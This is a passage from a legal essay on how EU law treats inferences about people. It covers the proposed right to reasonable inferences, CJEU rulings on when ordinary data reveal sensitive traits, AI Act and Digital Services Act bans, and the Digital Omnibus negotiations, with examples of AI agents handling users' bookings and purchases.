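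The reply is that a useful justification need not reveal much. The battery lender could disclose that it uses battery records, what it infers from them and how often those inferences are wrong, without publishing its code or the weight it gives each factor. It could show the rest to a regulator in confidence. Some companies would still lose a valuable secret, which for the battery lender may be that battery records predict default.

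A company might also object that an inference is an opinion, and that it has a right to form opinions and choose its customers. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. Wachter and Mittelstadt quote the American judge Richard Posner, who argued that if people may misrepresent their character, others have a legitimate interest in discovering the truth. A lender that suspects an applicant of hiding her debts has such an interest.

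Wachter and Mittelstadt answer that their right would leave the final judgement with the company. That answer works for challenging an inference afterwards. It works less well for the duty to justify one in advance, because that duty would stop a company from acting at scale on an opinion it could not defend. The better reply is that the duty applies to using opinions in bulk to make decisions about people, which the law already regulates in lending and employment. Freedom of expression also supports the right, since people who cannot tell what their searches or purchases will reveal may start to censor themselves.

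Justifying inferences is probably a greater burden for developers of AI agents than for developers of the systems that Wachter and Mittelstadt had in mind. A lender with one scoring model can test it once and publish the results. An agent may draw thousands of conclusions about its users, including many that nobody planned, so its developer cannot give an error rate for each in advance. The developer might be able to justify whole classes of inference, such as conclusions about a user's budget during a shopping task, and block the rest. The block might not work, because the agent could still use a conclusion without stating it.

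Another objection is that the law would cover too much. Nadezhda Purtova, a legal scholar whose work Wachter and Mittelstadt discuss, has warned that the broad definition of personal data is turning data protection into a "law of everything". If any information that affects a person can be personal data, almost all information eventually will be. The worry is stronger after *Nowak*, which treated opinions about people as personal data, because such opinions are everywhere.

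Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that a broad definition does little harm if the rights attached to inferences are weak. This describes the present law fairly well, but it cannot be used to defend their proposal to strengthen those rights. They also want protection to depend more on how someone uses data and with what effect than on whether the data identify anyone. One of their examples is a shopping cart that recommends products based on its contents and how fast the customer pushes it, without identifying the customer. Extending the law to such cases would take it closer to what Purtova fears.

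A better answer is that the proposal is limited. It would leave most opinions alone and apply the heaviest duties only to inferences that invade privacy, damage reputation or support important decisions. Those limits would have to hold in practice, however, and "invades privacy" could describe a great many conclusions about a person.

### How much of the right already exists

The GDPR already requires controllers to process personal data fairly, keep them accurate, and use only what is relevant to the purpose, but Wachter and Mittelstadt think these principles are too weak to make a new right redundant. They are persuaded by an argument that "fairness" in the GDPR mostly means telling people what is being done with their data, though other scholars give it more substance. The European Data Protection Board has linked fairness to what people reasonably expect, and Wachter and Mittelstadt object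 that a practice can become normal without being justified. They also say that the accuracy and relevance principles seem to apply only to input data.

This last claim is doubtful. In *Nowak*, the Court of Justice warned that if the examiner's comments were not personal data, the rules on data quality and on the legal grounds for processing would not apply to them. That implies that both sets of rules apply to assessments. A regulator could therefore act against a retailer whose pregnancy scores were badly wrong, or a lender with no legal ground for its battery scores, without a new right.

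The proposal would still add a duty to disclose the justification for an inference in advance, so people would no longer have to discover the inference themselves before anyone examined it. It would also add the test of acceptability, which an accurate inference can fail. A duty of accuracy cannot help people whose illness a company has inferred correctly, but the acceptability test might protect them.

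European bodies have endorsed parts of the idea but have not created the right. Wachter and Mittelstadt note that the Article 29 Working Party called for audits of the accuracy and relevance of automated decisions. In 2010 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, recommended that controllers periodically re-evaluate the quality of their data and statistical inferences.

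The closest precedent cited for the proposed right was a German rule on credit scoring, which came into force in 2010 and has since lapsed. It required a scientifically sound method and lawfully obtained data relevant to the prediction. A company could not base a score on a person's address alone, and if it used the address at all, it had to tell the person and keep a record of having done so. The battery lender could probably have met these conditions if it had obtained its records lawfully. The rule restricted the use of addresses because they can reveal so much else about a person, but it placed no similar limit on phone battery data.

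## The Lithuanian ethics declaration: when ordinary data count as sensitive

Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right would add least where Article 9 of the GDPR already applies. Its ban obviously covers a medical file, but it was less clear whether it also covered ordinary data from which someone could infer a person's illness or sexuality.

The CJEU's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) settled much of the question of when ordinary data count as sensitive. OT, as the judgment calls him, ran a publicly funded environmental organisation in Lithuania. Lithuanian law required people in such posts to declare their private interests, and in February 2018 the country's Chief Official Ethics Commission found that OT had broken the law by failing to do so. He challenged the decision in court, arguing that the law did not apply to him and that, even if it did, publishing his declaration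 would invade his privacy and that of the people he had to name.

The form asked for the name, employer and business interests of the declarant's spouse, cohabitee or partner. It also asked about gifts worth more than €150, transactions above €3,000, and relatives or acquaintances who might create a conflict of interest. The commission published most of these answers on its website. The law barred it from publishing "special personal data", such as information about health or sex life. If a man's declaration names another man as his partner, any reader can infer that he is gay or bisexual, even though a partner's name does not look like special personal data. The Lithuanian court worried that this could cause the couple serious trouble, and asked the CJEU whether publishing such details counted as processing special category data.

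### "Revealing" and "concerning"

The difficulty lay in the wording of Article 9, which bans the processing of data "revealing" someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, but of data "concerning" their health, sex life or sexual orientation. Advocate General Pikamäe pointed out the difference. Data can reveal something indirectly, as when a reader infers ethnic origin from a surname, but "concerning" seems to require a closer link. On a literal reading, the ban would therefore cover indirect disclosure of a person's religion but not of their sexual orientation.

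The CJEU rejected that reading, partly because the GDPR itself defines "data concerning health" as data that "reveal" information about a person's health. The Court also relied on the GDPR's aim of a high level of protection for private life and on the purpose of Article 9. Processing sensitive data can interfere very seriously with a person's rights, and the ban would lose much of its effect if it did not cover data that disclose sensitive information indirectly.

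The textual argument is the weaker one because it relies on a definition of health data. The GDPR has no matching definition of data concerning sexual orientation, so the health definition shows only that the drafters used the two words loosely. The argument from purpose is better, because a man whose neighbours learn from his partner's name that he is gay is just as exposed as if the website had stated it. But this argument has no obvious limit, since a great many ordinary facts can expose a person to someone else.

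The Court found fault with the Lithuanian law under the GDPR's ordinary rules before it turned to Article 9. It held that naming partners online went further than fighting corruption required, since the website could have referred to "a partner" and listed that person's interests. The commission had argued that it lacked the staff to check every declaration, and the Court replied that a shortage of staff cannot justify interfering with fundamental rights. The Court's answer on Article 9 covered only publication on a public authority's website, but later cases applied the same reasoning to companies.

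### Websites, medicines and a public statement

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU considered how Facebook collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps, linked the data to their accounts and used them. Germany's competition authority had objected to this in 2019. The Court held that Facebook was processing special category data if visits to sites related to subjects on the Article 9 list allowed such information to be revealed, about the user or anyone else. Sometimes a visit would be enough even if the user typed nothing in.

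The Court also held that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A company therefore cannot escape Article 9 by showing that it wrongly flagged a healthy person as ill, and nobody has to establish who is really ill before the protection applies.

The judgment is less helpful on which visits count. The German court had to determine whether the data "actually allow" sensitive information to be revealed, but Barczentewicz complained in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2* that the CJEU offered little guidance on how to do so. Regular use of a dating app for gay men is strong evidence of orientation, but a journalist may read a party's website every day without supporting the party. Advocate General Rantos doubted whether the law should, or always could, distinguish between being interested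 in a subject and belonging to the group concerned, according to JD Supra's *CJEU Advocate General Issues Opinion*. Without that distinction, the journalist's visits would be as sensitive as a party member's.

The CJEU addressed similar uncertainty in *Lindenapotheke* (2024). One German pharmacist had sued another for selling medicines on Amazon without first getting customers' consent to the processing of their health data. The medicines were available only from pharmacies but did not need a prescription. Customers entered their name, delivery address and order details. Germany's Federal Court of Justice was unsure whether this information was health data, since anyone can buy such a medicine for somebody else. Advocate General Szpunar advised the CJEU that it was not (Fratini, 2024).

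The Court disagreed with him. An order links a medicine, and therefore what it is for, to an identifiable person. The data need only be "capable of revealing" something about that person's health through collation or deduction, and "a certain degree of probability" that the medicine is for the customer is enough. The data may also reveal another person's health, for example if the parcel goes to that person's home or the customer mentions a relative in the order. By the same reasoning, a woman's order for glucose test strips would probably be health data even if the strips were for her father.

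Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Using data protection law to fight data related anticompetitive conduct* (2024) describes this as a "probabilities test". The Court did not specify how probable the conclusion must be, so the term makes the test sound more exact than it is. The Court also held that the GDPR does not stop national law from letting a competitor sue over a breach, so a company that mishandles inferred health data may have to answer to competitors as well as customers and regulators.

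On the same day in October 2024, the Court decided a case that the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems had brought against Meta. Article 9 has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". The Court had read this exception narrowly in the earlier Facebook case. Visiting a website does not make the visit public, and clicking a "Like" button makes the click public only if the user has knowingly chosen to let anyone see it. The exception covers only what people publish about themselves, so a woman who announces her sister's pregnancy has not made it public on her sister's behalf.

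Schrems mentioned that he was gay during a streamed public panel discussion, while criticising Facebook's use of personal data. datenrecht.ch quotes the Court's view that he may well have made his orientation public by saying this, subject to checks by the Austrian court. Lawyersweek's *CJEU C-446/21 Schrems* explains that Meta could also identify his interest in such subjects from his activity on other sites and apps, and could target advertisements at him accordingly. According to the summary in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the Court ruled that his statement did not authorise Meta to process other data about his orientation, such as data from those sites, to personalise advertising.

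The law can therefore treat two pieces of data differently even if they establish the same fact. A newspaper could probably report what Schrems said on the panel, but Meta could not treat his statement as permission to infer his sexual orientation from his browsing. This makes sense because browsing data may reveal much more, such as whom he is seeing or what worries him.

### A limit: the doping cases

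These earlier rulings all favoured a wide reading of Article 9. The CJEU's *Case C-474/24* (2026), decided in July, kept the same test but applied it more cautiously. Four athletes objected to Austrian anti-doping bodies publishing their names, sports, offences and bans. One of the bodies also named the banned substance. The athletes argued that this was health data.

The Court held that a doping ban is not in principle health data, because nothing in the announcement links the ban to the athlete's health. Even naming the substance generally doesn't make it health data, though it may when combined with other information about the athlete. The Court gave the example of someone who takes a banned substance because of a particular medical condition but never applied for the medical exemption. The Court left the Austrian court to check the actual announcements.

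At first sight, this conflicts with *Lindenapotheke*, because in both cases somebody linked a person's name to a drug. The Court does not compare the two cases, but a plausible reason for treating them differently is that people usually buy medicine because they, or someone close to them, are ill, whereas athletes often take banned substances to win. A link between a person and a drug is therefore much weaker evidence about health in a list of doping offences than in a pharmacy order.

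Even without Article 9, the CJEU regarded publication of the athletes' names as a serious interference with their privacy, because it could bring them social disapproval and because other websites could copy the information and keep it available after the original site removed it. The anti-doping bodies therefore still had to respect proportionality.

### Possible, intended or actually drawn

Lawyers could use any of three tests to decide when ordinary data become special category data: whether a sensitive inference is possible, whether the controller intends to make one, or whether anyone has drawn one. Suppose a man who says nothing about his religion uses an app to book a table for six at a halal restaurant at sunset during Ramadan, when Muslims break their daily fast.

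| Test | When the booking is special category data | Position of the CJEU |
|---|---|---|
| An inference is possible | If the booking points to the religion of an identifiable person, alone or with other information | Accepted, with limits |
| An inference is intended | If the company processes bookings in order to learn customers' religion | Rejected as a requirement |
| An inference is actually drawn | Once a person or a program has labelled the customer as Muslim | Not required |

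The booking probably counts as sensitive data if the test is whether an inference is possible. The restaurant, the hour and the date together make it fairly likely that the man is Muslim, though he might be a Christian taking Muslim colleagues out to dinner. A lunch booking at the same restaurant in another month would be much weaker evidence of his religion, since many non-Muslims eat halal food. The old dispute about "revealing" and "concerning" would not have helped the company, because Article 9 uses "revealing" for religion.

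A test based on intention would exempt a company that only wants to reserve the table, but not one that sorts its customers by religion to sell advertising. The advantage is that companies could tell in advance which rules applied, since they usually know what they are trying to do. The CJEU rejected this test in the Facebook case and again in *Lindenapotheke*, and the Lithuanian case shows why. The ethics commission wanted to prevent corruption and had no interest in anyone's sexuality, but visitors to its website could still have learned about it.

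Under a test based on inferences actually drawn, the booking would not count as sensitive until somebody drew a sensitive conclusion about the man. The rulings do not support this requirement either. OT had never filed a declaration, so nobody could have inferred anything from it, and the Court did not ask whether the pharmacist had drawn any conclusions about customers' health. The phrase "actually allow" in the Facebook ruling does not support the test, because it refers to what the data make possible, not what Facebook concluded.

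An inference that someone has already drawn should still be enough to make data sensitive, even though it is not required. If the app's records contain the entry "Muslim", that entry directly reveals a religious belief, however weak the evidence for it was. Article 9 would cover the entry even if it were false.

None of these rulings binds courts in the UK, which left the EU's legal system at the end of 2020 but kept Article 9 in its own version of the GDPR. British courts may take the rulings into account. The UK can therefore give more weight to intention than the CJEU does, and a company with customers in London and Paris cannot assume both countries will treat the same booking alike.

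### Whether everything becomes sensitive

Critics of the wide reading say it could turn almost all personal data into special category data. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* called the Court's interpretation in the Lithuanian case very broad and expected a significant impact on organisations that process personal data. The facts of that case suggest how far the reading could go, because heterosexuality is also a sexual orientation and nearly every record that names a husband or wife reveals one. An employer's list of emergency contacts would therefore count as special category data, and so would a florist's order for an anniversary. Surnames can suggest ethnicity, and in the smartphone study by Radway and colleagues, the system guessed a participant's church from the neighbourhood.

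If ordinary data counted as sensitive, a florist would have to ask for explicit consent to deliver flowers. It can normally rely on its contract with the customer as a legal ground, but Article 9 has no exception for such contracts. If every business asked for consent, people would presumably stop reading the requests, and truly sensitive data would be no better protected. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law* similarly argues that *Lindenapotheke* may have unintended consequences for companies and for the EU's economic and social development.

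One reply is that context limits the test. The doping judgment is the best evidence for this, because the Court refused to treat a drug's name as health data in every context. Similarly, people can infer little about someone's religion from a surname in a phone book, but a lot from the same surname on a synagogue's membership list. On this view, a court should look at the whole setting, including what other information is available and who can see it. The reply is sound, but it gives companies little certainty. In both the Facebook and the doping cases, the Court told national judges to examine the circumstances, so a florist cannot be sure before a delivery how a judge would classify the data.

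A related reply is that remote possibilities should not count. The Court has accepted a degree of probability without setting a minimum, so there is room for one. A minimum would exclude the guess, based on a neighbourhood, that someone attends a particular church, at least where most residents belong to other churches or none. Requiring some likelihood is consistent with treating accuracy as irrelevant, because likelihood is about how strongly data of this kind point to a trait, whereas accuracy is about whether the conclusion is true of a particular person. Most people who buy a hay fever remedy have hay fever, so the order is health data even when the buyer is collecting it for a neighbour.

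A threshold alone would not protect people from inaccurate inferences. Most of the people flagged by the imperfect medical test described earlier were healthy, so a court might decide that data supporting such a poor guess cannot reveal anyone's health. Yet a company could still treat everyone flagged as ill. The threshold should therefore apply only to the raw data, and the resulting label should count as health data however likely it is to be wrong. Under the same rule for religion, the neighbourhood list would not count as sensitive, but a file that assigns a religion to each resident would.

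The remaining reply is to limit Article 9 to companies that seek sensitive information. This would solve the florist's problem completely, but the CJEU has ruled it out, and it would not have protected the couples on the Lithuanian website. Purpose still matters under the exceptions. Explicit consent must be for specified purposes, and a public body that relies on a substantial public interest must show that the processing is necessary for that interest. But the CJEU reads the exceptions strictly, so they do little to help a business that has no public task and does not provide healthcare.

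Considering both context and likelihood is the better answer to the objection, even though it makes the law less predictable. This approach explains the results in the pharmacy and doping cases, and under it most neighbourhood lists and restaurant lunches would not count as sensitive data. The emergency contact list remains a problem because the inference about sexual orientation is strong and obvious. If the reasoning in the Lithuanian case applies there, many employers are probably breaking the law and no one objects. Solove goes further and argues against having lists of sensitive data at all. EU institutions have considered changes to Article 9.

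### An agent that could infer but does not

Suppose the man with the Ramadan booking has an AI agent to manage his diary. It reserves the table and sends the invitations, but never concludes that he is Muslim. The company running the agent probably still could not rely on an ordinary legal ground, because the CJEU's rulings suggest that Article 9 can apply even if nobody intended or drew an inference about his religion. The pharmacist in *Lindenapotheke* processed health data simply by handling the orders.

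An instruction not to infer religion, like the one Microsoft gave its Phi model, would therefore not take the booking outside Article 9. It limits what the agent does with the data, but the data could still reveal religion. The instruction could be useful anyway, because it makes misuse less likely and could help the company show that it uses no more data than it needs.

A law that depended on the inferences an agent actually drew would be difficult to enforce. A regulator would have to find out what the agent had concluded while it was choosing a restaurant, and an agent can act on a conclusion without writing it down. Asking what could be inferred from the data may seem harsh on a developer who has taken care, but it lets the regulator start from the records the agent had access to.

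Agents pose a harder problem because they have access to so many records. Records that are harmless separately can be revealing together, as in the counselling example from Yang and colleagues. The CJEU has accepted that data can become health data in combination with other information. It has not decided whether this applies when an agent could combine the data but has not done so. In the Facebook case, the company actually linked the visits to users' accounts, and in the Lithuanian case, anyone with an internet connection could have read the names. An agent that can open both the calendar and the inbox, but has opened only one, falls between these two cases.

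The Court also has not decided whose ability to draw inferences sets the standard. Any reader could draw the conclusion from a partner's name, but a language model can draw some conclusions from a year of bookings that most people would miss. If the standard is the best available model, the same records could become special category data as models improve. If it is an ordinary reader, the law would not cover the inferences that distinguish agents from a careful human assistant. It seems more sensible to ask what the company's own system could infer with reasonable reliability, since that is the risk its users face, but there is no ruling to that effect.

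Bulk collection is a more immediate concern. In the Facebook case, the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. Almost any inbox contains a sensitive item, such as a message from a clinic or a union. An agent that copies the entire inbox into its memory to find a restaurant's confirmation would probably bring all of it under Article 9. Searching for the restaurant's name and opening only that message is easier to defend, because the agent separates the data before collecting them. How an agent searches may therefore matter more in law than any instruction about what to conclude.

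Where Article 9 applies, the company will usually need explicit consent. The man can give that consent only for himself, but the booking may also reveal the religion of the five guests he named on the invitation.

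## EU legislation on inference: bans and proposed exceptions

Explicit consent can lift the ban in Article 9 of the GDPR, but two newer EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, prohibit certain inferences or uses of them even if the person consents. Both prohibitions are narrow. An AI agent could infer a pregnancy from a calendar or a religion from a restaurant booking without breaching either.

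### Faces, voices and emotions

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans a few practices altogether. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that categorise individual people by their biometric data to infer their sexual orientation or sex life, their race, their politics, their religion or philosophical convictions, or whether they belong to a trade union. Biometric data are what software extracts from someone's body or behaviour, such as the geometry of a face or the sound of a voice. A company that breaks this ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

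If an agent sorting photos for a dating service infers from a man's face that he is gay, the ban probably applies, but it probably doesn't if the agent infers this from a rainbow flag he is holding, because a flag is not biometric data. Calendars, contacts and shopping lists are not biometric either. The ban also covers fewer traits than Article 9 of the GDPR. It leaves out health, so the AI Act does not forbid a system to infer from a man's voice that he has Parkinson's disease, although the GDPR may.

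The Act defines these systems by their purpose, which is to assign people to categories, so the ban seems to depend on intention. The CJEU refused to make Article 9 depend on it. The company behind a general voice assistant could argue that the assistant exists to answer questions and that any guess about a speaker's ethnicity is a side effect. That argument would be weaker if the company knew about the guesses and had not tried to prevent them. The ban exempts some police work and the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, for example to check that a photo collection includes enough dark-skinned faces.

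Another ban covers systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission limited this ban to emotions inferred from biometric data. The ban therefore prohibits a call centre from using software that detects anger in its employees' voices. It would not cover an office agent that infers from the wording of an employee's emails that she is unhappy, although her employer would learn much the same thing.

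### Advertising and the case of X

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act bars online platforms, which store what their users post and make it public, from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data. Platforms run by small companies are exempt. The ban has no exception for consent, so Facebook could not target a user as a gay man even with his permission. The Act takes its definition of special category data from Article 9 of the GDPR, so the Court's broad reading of that article should apply here too.

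The ban in Article 26 covers only advertising. A platform that infers a user's religion in order to recommend videos does not breach it, though the platform still needs an exception under the GDPR. Financial hardship is not special category data, so the article does not stop a platform from advertising payday loans to people it believes are short of money. The ban may not cover agents at all, because a conversation with an agent is normally private, and a company that sold advertisements inside it could argue that it was not running an online platform.

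The evidence about X, formerly Twitter, comes mainly from its advertising system. In September 2023, shortly after the ban began to apply to the largest platforms, the Commission bought advertisements on X to promote a proposed law on child abuse material. It set the advertisements to exclude users whom X associated with terms such as "Christian" and "Brexit", or with politicians such as Marine Le Pen. The privacy group noyb, which Max Schrems founded, filed complaints against the Commission and X. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the Commission had processed special category data unlawfully. In 2025 AI Forensics and other groups complained that commercial advertisers on X had similarly used political and religious terms.

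These settings show that X let advertisers sort people by interests that can reveal their politics. They are weaker evidence that X had concluded any particular user was conservative, because the system may only have matched words people used or accounts they followed. Under the Court's reading of Article 9, that distinction may not help X, although the Court has not settled how strongly an interest must point to a belief. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches, including an inadequate public archive of advertisements, which makes this kind of targeting harder to investigate.

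### Using sensitive data to detect bias

A company cannot check whether its hiring software rejects Muslims at a higher rate than other applicants unless it knows which applicants are Muslim. The AI Act therefore allowed developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, to process special category data to find and correct bias. They could use it only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they had to restrict access to it and delete it afterwards.

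In June 2026 the EU widened this exception through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*, and the Council announced its final approval on 29 June, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the exception now also covers developers and deployers of systems that are not high-risk. The company behind an ordinary shopping agent could therefore use data on ethnicity to test whether the agent recommends worse offers to some groups. The processing must still be "strictly necessary", and Inside Privacy's *EU AI Act Update* explains that the exception applies only in exceptional cases and only if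 every safeguard is met.

The hiring company may never have asked applicants about their religion, and it might be tempted to infer it from their names. The exception could in principle cover that inference, but an audit based on it would be poor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are Muslim, and the software accepts 20% of them and 40% of everyone else. The company then labels applicants by name, and the labels are right for 90% of people in each group.

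| Group | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Not Muslim | 900 | 360 | 40% |
| Labelled Muslim | 180 | 54 | 30% |
| Labelled not Muslim | 820 | 326 | about 40% |

The real gap is 20 percentage points, but the company would measure a gap of about 10, because half of the people it labelled Muslim are not Muslim. The company would also have created 90 false records of religious belief. Asking applicants to state their religion voluntarily would usually give better data, which makes it hard to argue that the inference is strictly necessary.

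### The Digital Omnibus

The bias exception does not change the wording of Article 9. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it in a separate bill, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), generally known as the Digital Omnibus.

A leaked earlier draft would have gone much further. According to Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification GDPR and ePrivacy*, it limited the Article 9 ban to data that "directly reveals" one of the listed traits, but the Commission dropped that limit before publishing the proposal. The limit would have undone most of the Court's case law on indirect disclosure. The name of a man's partner on a Lithuanian website, or an order for glucose test strips, would probably have become ordinary personal data. An entry reading "pregnant" might have stayed under the ban because it states the trait, but a retailer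 could have argued that a pregnancy score only estimates a probability and reveals nothing directly.

The published proposal kept the existing scope of Article 9 and added a conditional exception for developing and operating AI systems. Under a separate provision, Article 88c, companies could rely on their legitimate interests to process personal data for AI. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data.

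On 10 February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they opposed the new definition of personal data, saw no need for the provision on legitimate interests and asked for clarity about the scope of the exception for sensitive data. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* reports that they also wanted the words "incidental and residual" in the binding text of that exception.

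The governments accepted the first and last of these points but changed their minds about legitimate interests. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they had rejected Article 88c. Tar and Newman (2026) found that the idea was back in the Council's draft by 21 May. A vote planned for late June did not go ahead after Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

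The Council finally agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, sets out the main points on AI:

- Companies may rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system. This is now Article 88bis.
- Special category data may be present in training data only incidentally, as a residue, and companies may not collect them deliberately.
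- A company that finds such data must delete them. If that is technically impossible, it must keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.
- The definition of personal data stays as it is.

A proposed article would treat pseudonymised data, which has had names and similar identifiers removed, as not personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. In an experiment by Ko, Jeong and colleagues, agents recovered most of the identities in a set of film ratings, which suggests that fewer recipients will be able to claim truthfully that they cannot identify people.

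Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany's main complaint, Cornelißen writes, was that the text protected trade secrets too weakly. None of this is law yet. The June 2026 joint draft report by the two Parliament committees responsible for the bill largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council and the Commission only after that.

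### The case for a residual-data exception

Developers train large models on huge amounts of text, some of which inevitably mentions a named person's illness or religion. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that a strict reading of Article 9 would make such training permanently unlawful. The Court's rule on mixed sets of data in the Facebook case supports this argument, and a developer cannot realistically ask everyone mentioned on the web for explicit consent.

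The Court might, however, read the ban less strictly for developers, as it did for search engines, which also index sensitive pages unintentionally. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), it applied the ban to search engines only when someone asks for a search result to be removed. Developers would have to wait years to find out whether the Court would treat them similarly. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* welcomes the proposals mainly because they would provide legal certainty sooner.

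Industry groups also made an economic argument in a June 2026 letter, FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), urging the Council not to sacrifice European competitiveness for a quick agreement. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes the Council for having by then moved much of the reform from the binding articles into guidance and recitals.

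European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, opposes the exception because sensitive data could remain inside AI systems. The Council's version sets out a sequence of duties to avoid collecting such data, then remove them, then protect whatever cannot be removed. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) accepts that this sequence is stricter than the Commission's version, but recommends keeping the Commission's text, which contained the same exception. EDRi's reasoning better supports having no exception at all.

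The objection is strongest where removal is difficult. The June draft of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would let a developer keep the data if removing them would take "manifestly disproportionate effort", for example because the developer would have to re-engineer the model. That will be true of much of what a trained model has memorised. The duty to remove would then apply mostly to datasets, and people whose illness the model has memorised would depend on filters to keep it out of answers. They would lose real protection, but a ban that no developer of a large model could obey would not protect them much better.

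### Whether the exception covers a new conclusion

Most of this debate is about training data, but an agent that infers from a user's shopping that they have diabetes creates health information that was not in any dataset.

Under the Commission's wording, a company could argue that the exception covered an agent's conclusion that someone has diabetes. The exception applied to the operation of AI systems as well as their development, and drawing conclusions is part of operating an agent. The June draft is narrower, covering only "incidental and residual processing" in the development and "technical operation" of a system. The processing must therefore be both incidental and residual. The diabetes conclusion may well be incidental if the agent reached it while reordering groceries, but it is hardly residual, because nothing was left over from an earlier stage.

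A recital in the same draft excludes from the exception sensitive data "directly acquired by or provided to" the system during deployment. This exclusion clearly covers a clinic letter that a user uploads or that the agent opens in her inbox. It less clearly covers an inference, which the agent neither acquired nor received from anyone. A company might therefore claim that inferences remain within the exception. That would be an odd result, because the company would need explicit consent to process a doctor's diagnosis but not its agent's guess at the same diagnosis.

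The exception's conditions also count against the company. If it cannot remove residual data, it must prevent the system from using them to produce outputs. An agent that infers diabetes and then suggests sugar-free biscuits uses that conclusion to produce an output.

The company may still argue that an entry the agent has saved to memory, such as "has diabetes", is there only as a residue. Even if a regulator accepted this, the company would have to delete the entry as soon as it identified it. The company could not plead disproportionate effort, because deleting one line from a memory file is easy, unlike removing a fact from a model's weights.

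| Data | Does the exception in the June draft apply? |
|---|---|
| A named person's illness, swept up in training text | Yes, if the developer tried to filter such data out and removes what it finds |
| The same illness, memorised by the model and repeated in an answer | It may cover keeping the data, but not the answer |
| A clinic letter that a user gives the agent | No |
| The agent's new conclusion that the user has diabetes | Probably not |
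| The same conclusion, saved in the agent's memory | Probably not, and at best the company must delete it |

People who buy test strips often have diabetes. This generalization concerns no identifiable person, so a model can contain it without needing an exception. Article 9 becomes relevant when the agent applies it to someone's purchases.

Cornelißen's account of the October position also describes the exception in terms of residues in training data, which fits the same reading. The negotiators could still settle the point by adding a sentence that excludes conclusions a system draws in use from the exception. That sentence would be safer in the article than in a recital. Without the exception, a company whose agent infers illnesses would normally need explicit consent, as it does now.

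### Legitimate interests and inferences about money

The provision on legitimate interests could matter more for agents, because it covers their operation as well as their training. It does not lift the ban in Article 9, so it would not permit an agent to infer that a user is ill, but it could help a company justify inferring that the user is short of money.

noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that Article 88bis would make almost any processing lawful if it happened "in the context of AI", and would let the profits of AI companies override people's rights. Schrems calls this "digital expropriation". Cornelißen reads the text differently: a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, because that test is part of the legal ground itself. Cornelißen's reading seems the better one, and the June draft likewise said that the person's interests could override the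 company's. But noyb has a point about how the provision would work in a dispute. A regulator that wanted to stop an agent from inferring financial trouble would have to explain why the balance went against a use of data that the legislature had named as a typical legitimate interest.

They also disagree about the safeguards. noyb dismisses the Council's reference to the right to object, arguing that this right already applies. But outside direct marketing and research, it currently applies only when a company relies on legitimate interests or a public task. Cornelißen reports that the Council would extend it to all AI processing, whatever the legal ground. If so, a user could also object when the company says it needs the inference to perform its contract with her.

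A person may have to ask a company for her data before she can discover what it has inferred about her. The June draft would let the company refuse if it could demonstrate that she had an abusive intention, for example to provoke a refusal and then demand compensation. EDRi wants the law to state that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or exploratory. People looking for inferences especially need that protection because they don't know which conclusions to ask for.

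## Credit scores: inferences about money

Because the Article 9 ban does not cover inferences about money, a lender can usually rely on its legitimate interest in being repaid. Stricter rules apply when a company uses the conclusion to make a decision about the person. The main one, Article 22, gives people a right not to have a company decide about them purely by automated means, such as profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously.

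A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let them ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online loan application as an example of an automated decision. It was less clear how Article 22 applied when one company computed a score and another refused the loan.

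### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

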